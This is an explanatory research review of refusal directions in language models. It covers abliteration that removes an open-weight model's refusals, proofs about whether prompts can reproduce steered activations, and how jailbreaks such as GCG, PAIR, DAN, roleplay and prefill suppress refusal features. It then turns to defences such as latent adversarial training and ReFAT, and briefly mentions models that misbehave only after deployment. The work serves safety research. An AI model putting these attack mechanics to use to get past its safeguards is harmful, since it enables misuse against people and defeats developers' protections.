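| Public benchmarks | Harassment | 88 | 74 |
| Public benchmarks | Copyright | 50 | 40 |
| Public benchmarks | Chemical and biological | 100 | 88 |
| Public benchmarks | Illegal activities | 91 | 85 |

In the team's own test, the edited model refused just 7% of the cybersecurity requests, but its unweighted average refusal rate across the six subjects was 62%, which could make it seem fairly cautious. On the public benchmarks, the overall refusal rate, weighted by the number of requests in each subject, fell from about 86% to 66%, while the rate for cybercrime requests fell from 88% to 51%.

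The two tests give very different results for cybersecurity, and the public one is probably the better guide to requests the team did not have in mind. Hadetskyi and colleagues wrote the other test themselves, and they observed that the edited model complied less as requests became less similar to those they had used to find the direction. They also detected refusals by searching for 31 phrase patterns, which can count a useless reply as compliance.

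Kimi K2 was also an exception. Hadetskyi and colleagues tested the edit on 24 models. It targeted hacking, but on average refusals fell most for misinformation (22.3 percentage points), followed by cybercrime (15.5 points). Model size was a poor predictor of the drop, which was 38.9 points in Qwen3 8B and 1.4 in Qwen3 14B. Mistral Large did not change, but the researchers acknowledge that other tools can abliterate it by removing its refusals on every subject. A small drop in this experiment may therefore mean only that the edit did not suit the model.

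The edit hardly changed the models' knowledge. On a sample of MMLU questions, one model's score fell by 2.8 percentage points, and the other 23 models' scores moved by 0.6 points or less. The edit did change what the models would answer, but unevenly. The study treats cybersecurity as a single subject, however, and the team drew its cybersecurity requests mainly from offensive exercises, so the results might differ for other kinds of security work.

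### Are refusals in open models pointless?

Training an open-weight model to refuse may still be worthwhile even if anyone can remove the refusals or download a copy from someone who has. The usual argument is that refusals deter casual misuse and make an attack harder.

The reply's argument about cost is weak because only one person has to pay for the edit, and everyone else can copy the result. If a thousand people download a model that cost $4,400 to abliterate, the edit works out to $4.40 per person. GLM-5.3 does need data-centre hardware, but an attacker would have to rent that even if the model never refused anything.

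Refusals are more useful against casual misuse. Someone who makes a clearly harmful request to the original GLM-5.3 will usually get a refusal, and some people will stop there. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing edited models to everyone was another matter. The refusal protects against people who would misuse a model if it were easy but won't go looking for an edited one. The number of such people is unknown. The protection is also weak, since a cover story that takes no technical skill worked on GLM-5.3 nearly two times in three.

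Criminals do find alternatives to models that refuse their requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) analyses 212 cases of malicious services that used language models for purposes such as phishing and exploit code, some of them running on uncensored models. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that safety mechanisms can be a significant obstacle to criminals, who increasingly turn to uncensored models, models built for crime and jailbreaks of legitimate models. Refusals evidently hinder criminals, since they look for substitutes. But this mostly supports refusals in closed models, because uncensored open models are among the substitutes.

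The feared wave of attacks had not become visible by early October. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found no serious attacks publicly attributed to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. GLM-5.3's refusals do not explain the lack of reported attacks, since edited versions were online within days. More likely, the model adds less to a real attack than the tests suggest, or attackers had not yet made much use of it.

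Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 through training and with systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads the weights can get around all of these protections. Unless developers can train refusals that survive edits to the weights, a determined attacker is limited mainly by what the model learned in training and whether the developer releases the weights.

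## Can any prompt produce the edited internal state?

Someone who can only type prompts cannot delete a direction from a hosted model's activations. They could get the same result if some prompt put the unedited model into the state that the edit produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, for steering, almost surely no such prompt exists. They conclude that a successful steering attack is not evidence that a prompt could do the same. However, the theorem covers only exact matches, which an attacker doesn't need.

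### Different prompts give different states

Mishra and colleagues built on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proved that two different prompts almost surely cannot produce the same internal state. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. Here the input is a prompt and the output is the activation at its last token.

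The proof treats the model's weights, written Θ, as the variable. For two different prompts s and s′, let h be the squared distance between their activations:

h(Θ) = ‖r(s; Θ) − r(s′; Θ)‖²

The prompts collide if h is zero. A transformer combines smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, which makes h a "real-analytic" function: near any point, it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues needed only one setting of the weights at which the two activations differ, and they constructed one. Initial weights drawn from a continuous random distribution therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide, and they proved that ordinary gradient descent does not lead to a collision later.

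Exceptions are possible, but someone would have to create them deliberately. For example, if two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other changes nothing inside the model. The team looked for accidental collisions by comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

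Because each state belongs to one prompt, the team's algorithm, SipIt, can recover the prompt from the state. It uses the fact that a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. SipIt tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

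### Why a steered state matches no prompt

Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary and room for K tokens in the prompt:

number of prompts = V + V² + … + Vᴷ

The number of prompts up to any fixed length is enormous but finite. Even with no limit on length, the set of prompts is countable, because someone could list all the one-token prompts, then all the two-token prompts, and so on. At a given layer and token position, the unmodified model computes one activation for each prompt, so prompts reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call the rest of the space "holes".

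They define steering as adding the same vector v, multiplied by a strength λ, at every token:

steered activation = activation computed from the steered history + λv

At the first token there is no history, so the steered activation is the natural activation, r, plus λv. It equals another prompt's activation r′ only if λv is exactly r′ − r. There are countably many such differences, so a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of equalling any of a million numbers written down beforehand. For later tokens, where the history has changed too, Mishra and colleagues used the real-analytic argument with both the weights and the vector as variables.

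Attackers calculate the refusal direction from the model's own activations rather than choosing a random vector, so the vector and the activations that prompts can produce both depend on the same weights. A second theorem covers this case. The difference-in-means vector is one average of activations minus another, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights, and so is the distance between the steered activation and any given prompt's activation. As before, the proof needs only one setting of the weights where that distance is not zero. Mishra and colleagues built such settings by hand, in the simplest cases by zeroing most of the weights so that the model passes its input embeddings through unchanged.

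This proof assumes that the prompts in the two sets used to calculate the vector vary in length, and that no token position holds the same token throughout either set. Chat templates violate the second assumption as worded because they put the same markers around every request, and Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at those markers. The theorem probably still holds, since tokens that appear in both sets tend to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

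The third theorem covers a steering vector chosen to force a match with a target prompt. Someone can construct this vector by subtracting the original prompt's activation at one token from the target prompt's. Steering with it produces a match at that token, but Mishra and colleagues proved that the two sequences almost surely diverge at the next one.

### Does the proof cover ablation?

All three theorems concern an added vector, whereas directional ablation is a projection. It subtracts r̂(r̂ᵀx), whose size depends on the activation x. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that ablation can be written as an addition whose strength varies with the activation, but the strength in the theorems is constant. The experiments don't test ablation either, because Mishra and colleagues subtracted the whole refusal vector (λ = −1) instead of projecting it out.

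The conclusion seems to carry over, by a shorter argument that they do not give. After ablation, an activation's component along the refusal direction is exactly zero. A prompt can match the ablated activation only if the prompt's activation r′ also has a component of exactly zero, so r · r′ = 0, where r is the difference-in-means vector. This dot product is a real-analytic function of the weights, so finding one setting where it isn't zero is enough to show that it isn't zero for almost all weights.

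Many models add a constant term to the activation at each layer. Changing that term shifts r′ but not r, because the constant appears in both averages and cancels. If r is not zero, shifting r′ along r changes their dot product, so the dot product cannot be zero for every value of the constant. Therefore, almost surely no prompt produces an activation whose refusal component is exactly zero. A model without constant terms would need a different example.

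This result is much weaker than it sounds. A prompt that reduced the refusal component to a billionth of its usual size would still count as failing to reach the ablated state, even though ablation would have almost nothing left to remove.

### The search for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered each model either by subtracting the refusal vector or by adding an "evil" persona vector, using ten prompts for each vector. With the "evil" vector added, a model asked for career advice recommended sabotaging colleagues.

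SipIt recovered the original prompts from the natural activations in every model. Given the steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced a close match. SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, and the first activation depends only on the first token, so this failure rules out one candidate per vocabulary token. That is well over 100,000 candidates, but a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. It doesn't rule out a longer prompt whose later activations match.

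The team then took the nearest token at each position anyway. To their surprise, this usually recovered the original prompt, even with stronger steering, and the model answered the reconstructed prompt as it would without steering. They took this as a sign that steering shifts activations in a way no other prompt reproduces.

The result has a simpler explanation. Suppose another token's activation lies 10 units away from the original, at right angles to the steering vector. Steering by 5 units leaves the activation 5 units from the original and √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2, from the other token's. The original stays closer at any steering strength. The result therefore shows that the steering vector does not point from one token towards another, which is expected of a vector that represents refusal.

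A second experiment tested longer prompts. Models can learn to comply from examples, so the team put between 1 and 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. They measured how far the activations on the test request and its answer were from the steered ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the activations were closest with no examples. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones. In the other models, the distance also tended to rise with more examples, but only slightly.

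Mishra and colleagues infer that the two attacks work through different mechanisms, which may be right, but total distance is a poor test of this. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first of which measures refusal. An ordinary harmful request gives (1, 0), and steering moves it to (0, 0). If the examples move it to (0, 3), they remove refusal just as completely, but the activation is now 3 units from the steered one, while the original was only 1 unit away. Adding dozens of examples changes much else in an activation, including whatever represents the preceding text. Measuring the component along the refusal direction would separate the change in refusal from these other changes, and other researchers have done this for jailbreak prompts.

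The team's count of successful attacks is also rough, because they treated any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. One of their sample replies, to a hacking request that followed 64 examples, contained no refusal but described a social media program to promote a secure network, which would be of no use to a hacker.

Three smaller attempts also failed. The automatic prompt optimiser GEPA produced a prompt that quoted part of the steered answer and told the model to continue it, but in the published example the model refused. In the second attempt, Llama 3.2 1B copied the steered answer word for word when shown it and asked to, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. The third, prefix tuning, put 1 to 15 extra vectors in front of the request and optimised them freely. It did not reproduce the steered answers either, although the theorems don't cover such inputs.

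### Exact and approximate matches

The fact that no prompt can exactly reproduce an edited internal state does not distinguish a dangerous edit from a trivial one. Suppose someone adds a random vector to a model's activations, and the vector is too small to change any word of the output. The first theorem applies to this vector just as it does to one that removes refusals, so almost surely no prompt produces the resulting state. Yet people can still get the same behaviour by typing prompts, because the edit did not change the output.

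The injectivity result leads to the same difficulty. If no two prompts share a state, then adding a comma to a question puts the model in a state that the original question can never produce, even though the model will usually answer both versions in much the same way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from activations to the model's next-token probabilities. If that extension holds, no two prompts produce exactly the same output probabilities. Different probabilities still often lead to the same text, because a model that always picks the most likely token will pick the same one whether its probability is 90% or 91%.

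A more useful question is how close a prompt can get. If x̃ is the steered activation and r(s) is the activation from prompt s, the gap is:

gap = minimum over prompts s of ‖x̃ − r(s)‖

The theorems establish that the gap is almost surely greater than zero. An attacker needs the gap to be small enough for the model to give the same harmful answer, and Mishra and colleagues leave to future work whether it is.

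The fact that prompts are countable doesn't settle whether one can produce a state close to the edited one. Fractions are also countable, and a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions as close to it as anyone likes. Real prompts have a maximum length, so they can't fill the space in this way, but there are a great many of them. For a model with 1,536 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, dividing the range of every coordinate in half creates 2¹⁵³⁶ boxes, or about 10⁴⁶², which is fewer than the number of 91-token prompts. Counting prompts therefore provides no evidence of a large gap between the edited state and the nearest state a prompt can produce. Some boxes may still contain no prompt's activation, because natural activations may be concentrated in a small part of the space.

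Exact matches are impossible because text comes in separate tokens. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) studied attackers who can feed a model any input vectors, including ones that correspond to no token. They proved that for any sequence of final activations, some such input makes a GPT-style transformer produce it. In a demonstration, they found input vectors that made GPT-2's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. They acknowledge that their proof does not apply directly to typed prompts, and it doesn't show that the right input is easy to find. Prefix tuning is a weaker test because it leaves the request's own tokens in place.

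*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead starts from the prompt and expresses its effect as a change to the activations on the rest of the text. This change depends in a complicated way on the weights, the prompt and the reply so far, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, altering one existing token's activation has exactly the same effect on one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention component) as adding a token to the prompt. If the activation that reads from the context then changes, the error is at most proportional to the new activation's distance from the set of activations where the match is exact. The match generally became less accurate when they used more tokens.

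This does not contradict Mishra and colleagues. Zhu and Zhu start with a prompt and look for a vector that imitates it, while an attacker without access to the activations has to start with the vector's effect and look for a prompt that reproduces it. The match also covers only one attention head, with the rest of the context fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim it extends to the whole model. But judging whether a prompt comes close enough would require a result like their error bound.

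Finite precision complicates the theorems further. Computers store activations with a limited number of bits, so a steered activation could exactly match one that a prompt produces. The probability of a match is then very low at best, not zero. According to von Strauss (2025) in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, the guarantee that training preserves injectivity also depends on idealised arithmetic. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models with prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding activations to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, but this leaves the activations free to take many more values than rounding the activations themselves.

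Those tests compare prompts with other prompts. The evidence for steered activations comes from a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, on which Mishra and colleagues again found no match. Rounding therefore weakens the proof but gives an attacker no obvious way to reach a steered state with a prompt.

### The same behaviour from a different state

An attacker wants a harmful answer and has no reason to care which activations produce it. Mishra and colleagues demonstrate this themselves with a very simple attack that makes the model begin its reply with a word that normally introduces an answer. They compared it with steering on 572 harmful requests and seven models. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

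| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

For five of the first six models, failure rates under the two attacks differed by about six percentage points or less. Gemma 3 1B failed somewhat less often under the forced opening. The team again counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which probably inflates the rates in all three columns. In one sample reply, Gemma 3 1B complied with the forced opening but immediately added a strong warning.

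The forced opening cannot work by recreating the steered state. It adds a word after the request, and a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so the activations on the request are the same as when the model refuses. Steering changes the activations on the request as well as those after it. Despite this internal difference, the two attacks had almost the same effect on most of these models.

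Mishra and colleagues call the forced opening a black-box attack because it needs no access to the model's internals. But it is a form of prefill, which requires control over the start of the reply. The middle column therefore applies only to people running a downloaded model and customers of some hosted services. A user who can only ask the model to start its reply a certain way has a weaker attack, because the model can refuse.

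The two attacks differ clearly only in the last row. Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its activations are being perturbed, stopped prefill completely, but steering still succeeded on 91% of requests. Steering succeeded on 99% with the ordinary Llama 3 8B, so an evaluator who tested only steering would have seen little difference between the two models. A customer limited to prefill would have seen success fall from 92.8% on the ordinary model to 0% on the trained one.

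This supports the team's recommendation that evaluators report resistance to prompts and resistance to internal edits separately. The theorem can't explain why only the retrained version of Llama 3 8B withstood the forced opening, because it applies equally to both versions. In each, the steered states are almost surely out of reach of any prompt. The result also covers only one very simple attack, and a more elaborate prompt might still get past the retrained model.

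## Do successful jailbreak prompts suppress the same feature?

A prompt that greatly lowers a model's activations along the refusal direction might prevent a refusal as effectively as ablating that direction. Several well-known jailbreaks lower these activations in small open models, and they fail when researchers restore the missing component. Other jailbreaks work at least partly by different means.

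The evidence comes from measuring activations along the refusal direction itself, not their total distance from a steered state, as in the experiment with in-context examples. Several of the studies below use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

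### What an adversarial suffix changes

Arditi and colleagues found a string of tokens that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing a harmful request when appended to it. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model three times: alone, with this adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Each time, they compared the activation at the last token with the refusal direction.

The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level seen for 128 harmless requests. The random suffixes rule out added length as the cause of the drop, which is necessary because any added text changes the activations.

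The team then looked at the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. These heads normally draw mainly on the tokens of the request. When the adversarial suffix was present, they drew on the suffix instead and wrote much less along the refusal direction. So the suffix seems to work by diverting these heads from the harmful words. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and one suffix in this part of their work.

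*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that the similarity fell when a model read jailbreak prompts, and concluded that ablating the refusal direction can simulate the worst-case impact of a jailbreak. The measurement doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Jailbreaks and ablation have an effect in common, but a jailbreak may have others that ablation lacks.

### Four attacks on three models

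Yu and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 400 HarmBench requests on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They tried the gradient-based attack GCG and three others:

- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies.
- AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- HumanJailbreaks is a fixed set of templates written by people, which anyone can copy and paste.

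For each attack, the team kept only the prompts that produced a harmful reply, according to HarmBench's classifier. They then calculated the average change at each layer:

shift = average activation with the attack − average activation on the same requests without it

Finally, they took the cosine similarity between this shift and −r, the reverse of the refusal direction. An attack that moved activations straight from the harmful average towards the harmless average would score 1.

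All four attacks shifted activations towards −r in all but the earliest layers of all three models. The similarity was well above that of a comparison direction, which the team made by splitting their harmful and harmless requests into two random groups and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. PAIR and HumanJailbreaks need only prompt access, so the pattern is not limited to attacks that use gradients.

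However, beating a random direction is again easy in a space with thousands of dimensions. A cosine of 0.4 would be more than enough, yet only 16% of the shift's squared length (0.4²) would lie along the refusal direction, and the rest would be other changes. Yu and colleagues also left out jailbreak prompts that failed, so the comparison can't show whether failed prompts shift the activations in the same way.

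### Putting the feature back

A drop along the refusal direction could be a side effect of a jailbreak that works some other way. To test this, Yu and colleagues ran the successful jailbreak prompts again while holding the refusal component at its usual level for a harmful request:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + h r̂

Here h is the average of r̂ᵀx over the original harmful requests, without the attack. Apart from this value, the formula is the same as the one for resetting the component to its harmless average.

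With r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) again, suppose that harmful requests have an average refusal component of h = 2. If a jailbreak produces the activation (1.5, −1), its refusal component is 0.1. Restoration gives (1.5, −1) − 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 0.52), whose refusal component is 2. This doesn't undo any changes the jailbreak made at right angles to r̂.

Yu and colleagues report that restoration effectively disabled all four attacks. It did little damage to the models' abilities. MMLU scores fell by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. On MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers in conversation, Llama-3 8B fell from 7.24 to 7.07 and Gemma 7B rose from 6.60 to 6.74.

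Suppression was therefore necessary for these attacks on these models. With the refusal component at its normal level, the jailbreaks' other effects were not enough for them to succeed. But this doesn't show that the attacks are equivalent to ablation, because they may also have changed the model's processing in other ways.

Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so another possible explanation is that adding enough of it forces a refusal however the jailbreak worked. The MT-Bench scores are some evidence against this, because a model that refused ordinary questions would have scored far lower. But the table of scores labels the edited models with the team's abbreviation for ablation, so the scores may come from models with the direction removed rather than added.

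*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows that a restoration test without a control can be misleading. Under prefill attacks, the model refused at most 7% of harmful requests. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests brought refusal back to 100%. Replacing it with the average for harmless requests did the same, so the first result can't be attributed to anything specific to harm.

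A narrower edit, which added only a harm direction, passed the test. It restored 48% of refusals, while random directions at right angles to the harm direction restored 14% on average. The random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one did better than the harm direction. Adding the harm direction during the first half of the reply restored 42% of refusals, but adding it during the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength.

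### Roleplay prompts that fail

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) include a comparison with failed jailbreaks, which Yu and colleagues do not. They put harmful requests inside four roleplay scripts, such as a military intelligence scenario. Across four models and two benchmarks, average refusal rates fell from 41–99% on plain requests to 0–10% under roleplay.

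The team paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Let r be the average harmful-minus-harmless difference for plain requests, and δ the same difference inside the roleplay. They calculated:

score = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means that the roleplay left the difference at full strength along r, and 0 means that it removed it. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, these were the scores in the later layers of three models:

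| Where the team measured | Roleplay succeeded | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the request | 0.75–0.80 | not quoted |
| Template tokens that open the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The difference in score between harmful and harmless requests mostly remains at the request itself but nearly disappears where the reply begins. The difference is smaller when the jailbreak succeeds, as the suppression account predicts, but the score falls by about 70% even when the model still refuses. Most of the drop therefore comes from the roleplay text, whether or not the jailbreak works, and the additional drop in successful jailbreaks is much smaller.

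The Llama and Qwen models had a short system prompt with the plain requests but not with the roleplay, and this difference might have affected their scores. Gemma had no system prompt in either case and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

Chowdhury and colleagues also restored the missing difference, which brought refusals back to 100% in the best cases. They call this test exploratory because they used the same requests to calculate the edit and measure its effect. In a related test on new requests, they shifted activations towards those the model produces without the roleplay's scenario. Harmful compliance fell, but largely because the model refused more requests of every kind. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1 8B and 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B.

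The team's experiments on single attention heads show that undoing one internal change can defeat a jailbreak, even though making the same change by hand would achieve much less. When they gave three heads in Llama-3.1 8B the outputs they would have had without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. Copying the scenario outputs into a prompt that lacked the scenario raised compliance by only 20.5 points. For another group of heads, which responded to the roleplay's closing instructions, compliance fell by 29.5 points in the first test and rose by 1.2 in the second.

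### Recognising harm without refusing

Yu and colleagues describe the refusal feature as a predictor of harmfulness and suggest that jailbreaks work by making requests look more benign to the model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

The study compared activations at two tokens. At the last token of the request, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, requests grouped by whether the model refused. Jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal at the later token, but some left the harmfulness signal strong at the earlier token.

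To check that the two signals have different effects, the team asked the model after each harmless request whether the prompt could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is the stronger one. In the comments on the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what counted as a refusal in this test. The team replied that they had counted "No", and that the refusal direction may simply lead the model to write words of refusal. If so, the model might answer "No" because steering makes that word more likely, and its answer would be weak evidence of how it represents the request.

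Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, which caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. This is further evidence that the signal survives some jailbreaks.

These findings are evidence against the idea that jailbreaks make a request look harmless to the model, but they don't weaken the comparison with ablation. A separate representation of harm can also survive ablation, so a jailbreak that lowers refusal and leaves harmfulness intact looks more like ablation than one that makes the request look harmless.

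A different kind of jailbreak is harder to reconcile with it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1 8B under three successful attacks. DAN gives the model a persona without rules, and CodeAttack hides the request in computer code. In a late layer, they found:

| Attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
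|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | active | suppressed | strong |
| PAIR | suppressed | active | strong |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

The comparison with ablation fits DAN well but not PAIR, where the model complied while its refusal signal was active. In all three cases, the signals were present again once the model was writing harmful text, apparently too late to stop it.

The PAIR result seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR shifts activations away from refusal. They studied an earlier Llama model and calculated only one direction per layer from harmful and harmless requests. If that direction partly represents harmfulness, a fall in harmfulness would look like suppressed refusal. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in late layers, so the answer may also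 depend on the layer.

### Safety features that jailbreaks leave active

Studies of smaller features also give mixed results. Swain and Dutta used PAIR to turn refused requests into successful jailbreaks, then compared the activity of the same safety features before and after. Of the 30 features, ten in each of three chat models, 20 became less active and 10 became more active. The largest fall was 80%, in Qwen3 1.7B.

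In Gemma 3 4B, the feature whose removal had stopped the most refusals became 16% more active under the PAIR jailbreak. An evaluator who ablated that feature would find a serious weakness, but a different weakness from the one PAIR exploited.

Most of the features that fell did so because other active features suppressed them. When Swain and Dutta amplified these suppressors eightfold on ordinary refused requests, 29% of the refusals turned into compliance, compared with 5% when they amplified random features. An attacker who can only write prompts has to find text that produces such a change. Researchers have used attacks on input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token, to help find jailbreaks in natural language.

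Restoring any one of the suppressed features rarely brought the refusal back. This probably doesn't conflict with the restoration test by Yu and colleagues, since many features can contribute to the refusal direction, and restoring the direction makes up for the suppression of all of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead deleted the three features that had grown most under attack, but this did not restore refusal in any of four successful jailbreaks.

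*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) looks for the smallest set of changes that would undo each jailbreak. The method resets one feature at one token to its value on the original request, recalculates which reset would help most, and repeats. On Llama-3.1 8B, it needed about six resets on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

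One of the jailbreaks Kumar and Ahuja examined told the model that it was in a "Developer Mode". They undid it by resetting two features in a middle layer, which strengthened one that responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to harmless requests for code. The jailbreak had therefore suppressed a safety feature and also activated another feature. Ablating the refusal direction would not activate that second feature. They mostly counted a refusal as restored when the first word of the reply matched the original refusal, and they acknowledge that this sometimes misclassifies a reply.

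Some jailbreaks still work on a model trained to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B this way, and GCG prompts could still get harmful answers from it by pushing it to reply in Italian or slang. They suggest the direction missed these cases because they had calculated it from a narrow range of language. There are few published examples, but if the training worked as intended, suppressing that direction alone should not have been enough to make the model comply.

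## Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

An attack can be useful in training even if few people could carry it out. If a model learns to refuse while its refusal direction is removed, a jailbreak prompt that only weakens the direction should have less effect. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B this way, and the success rate of GCG, an automated suffix attack, fell from 27.1% to 13.3%. Ablating the direction succeeded on 10.4% of requests, down from 53.3%, although other teams have had trouble reproducing that improvement.

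### Training on states that no prompt produces

Adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves and trains the model to handle them properly. It can only correct failures that the search finds. Evan Hubinger's 2019 forum post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, concerns models that perform well in training but would behave unacceptably on some input after release. If a model misbehaves only when a message carries a digital signature that its developers cannot forge, their search will never produce such a message.

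Paul Christiano proposed making the searcher's job easier by letting it supply a "pseudo-input", such as a description of the messages that would make the model misbehave, instead of a complete input. Developers with access to the model's internals can similarly look for activations that cause misbehavior, without finding a message that produces those activations.

Searching activations also takes less compute than searching text. An activation can change by any amount, so gradients show directly which small change would do the most harm, whereas a prompt can only change by whole tokens.

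This kind of training can protect a model against prompts even though a theorem shows that almost surely no prompt produces an exactly steered state. The training only has to cover the changes that prompts do cause. If a model behaved well under every change in a set that included those, it would also behave well under the prompts. But training for states that never occur may make the model less useful.

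### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) turns this idea into a contest between a perturbation and the model's weights. Let Hₓ be the model's activations on a harmful request x, and let δ be a perturbation from an allowed set T. The score z measures how strongly the model prefers refusing to complying:

z(H) = log P(refusal given H) − log P(harmful answer given H)

The training objective is then:

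maximise over the weights: average over requests x of [minimum over δ in T of z(Hₓ + δ)]

The inner step finds the perturbation that most favours the harmful answer. The outer step adjusts the weights so that refusal is still more likely. The set T usually contains every perturbation up to a certain length, because one of unlimited length could scramble the activations completely.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Casper and colleagues (2024), who perturbed a model's hidden layers instead of its input embeddings. This let them train against failures without examples of the inputs that trigger those failures. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) then aimed the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours.

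### Refusal feature adversarial training

The inner search makes LAT expensive. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a ready-made perturbation, the removal of the refusal direction. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), has four parts:

1. Every four training steps, calculate the difference-in-means vector r at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The vector needs updating because training changes the weights.
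2. Half of the time, subtract r from the activations on harmful requests in the later layers. Since r = μ − ν, this moves the average harmful activation onto the harmless average.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests, both with and without the subtraction.
4. Train the model to answer harmless requests, leaving their activations alone.

With p as the probability of subtraction, the loss on a harmful request is:

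loss = −p log P(refusal given H − r) − (1 − p) log P(refusal given H)

The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The last group discourages the model from refusing too much. After training, the model runs with nothing subtracted.

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with four other methods. Refusal training uses the same data without the subtraction. R2D2 trains on suffixes found by GCG, and continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the input embeddings. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3 8B, in per cent, averaged over three judges. The last column counts forward passes (running the model) and backward passes (calculating gradients), relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

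| Training | Ablation | GCG | PAIR | Human templates | AutoDAN | No attack | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
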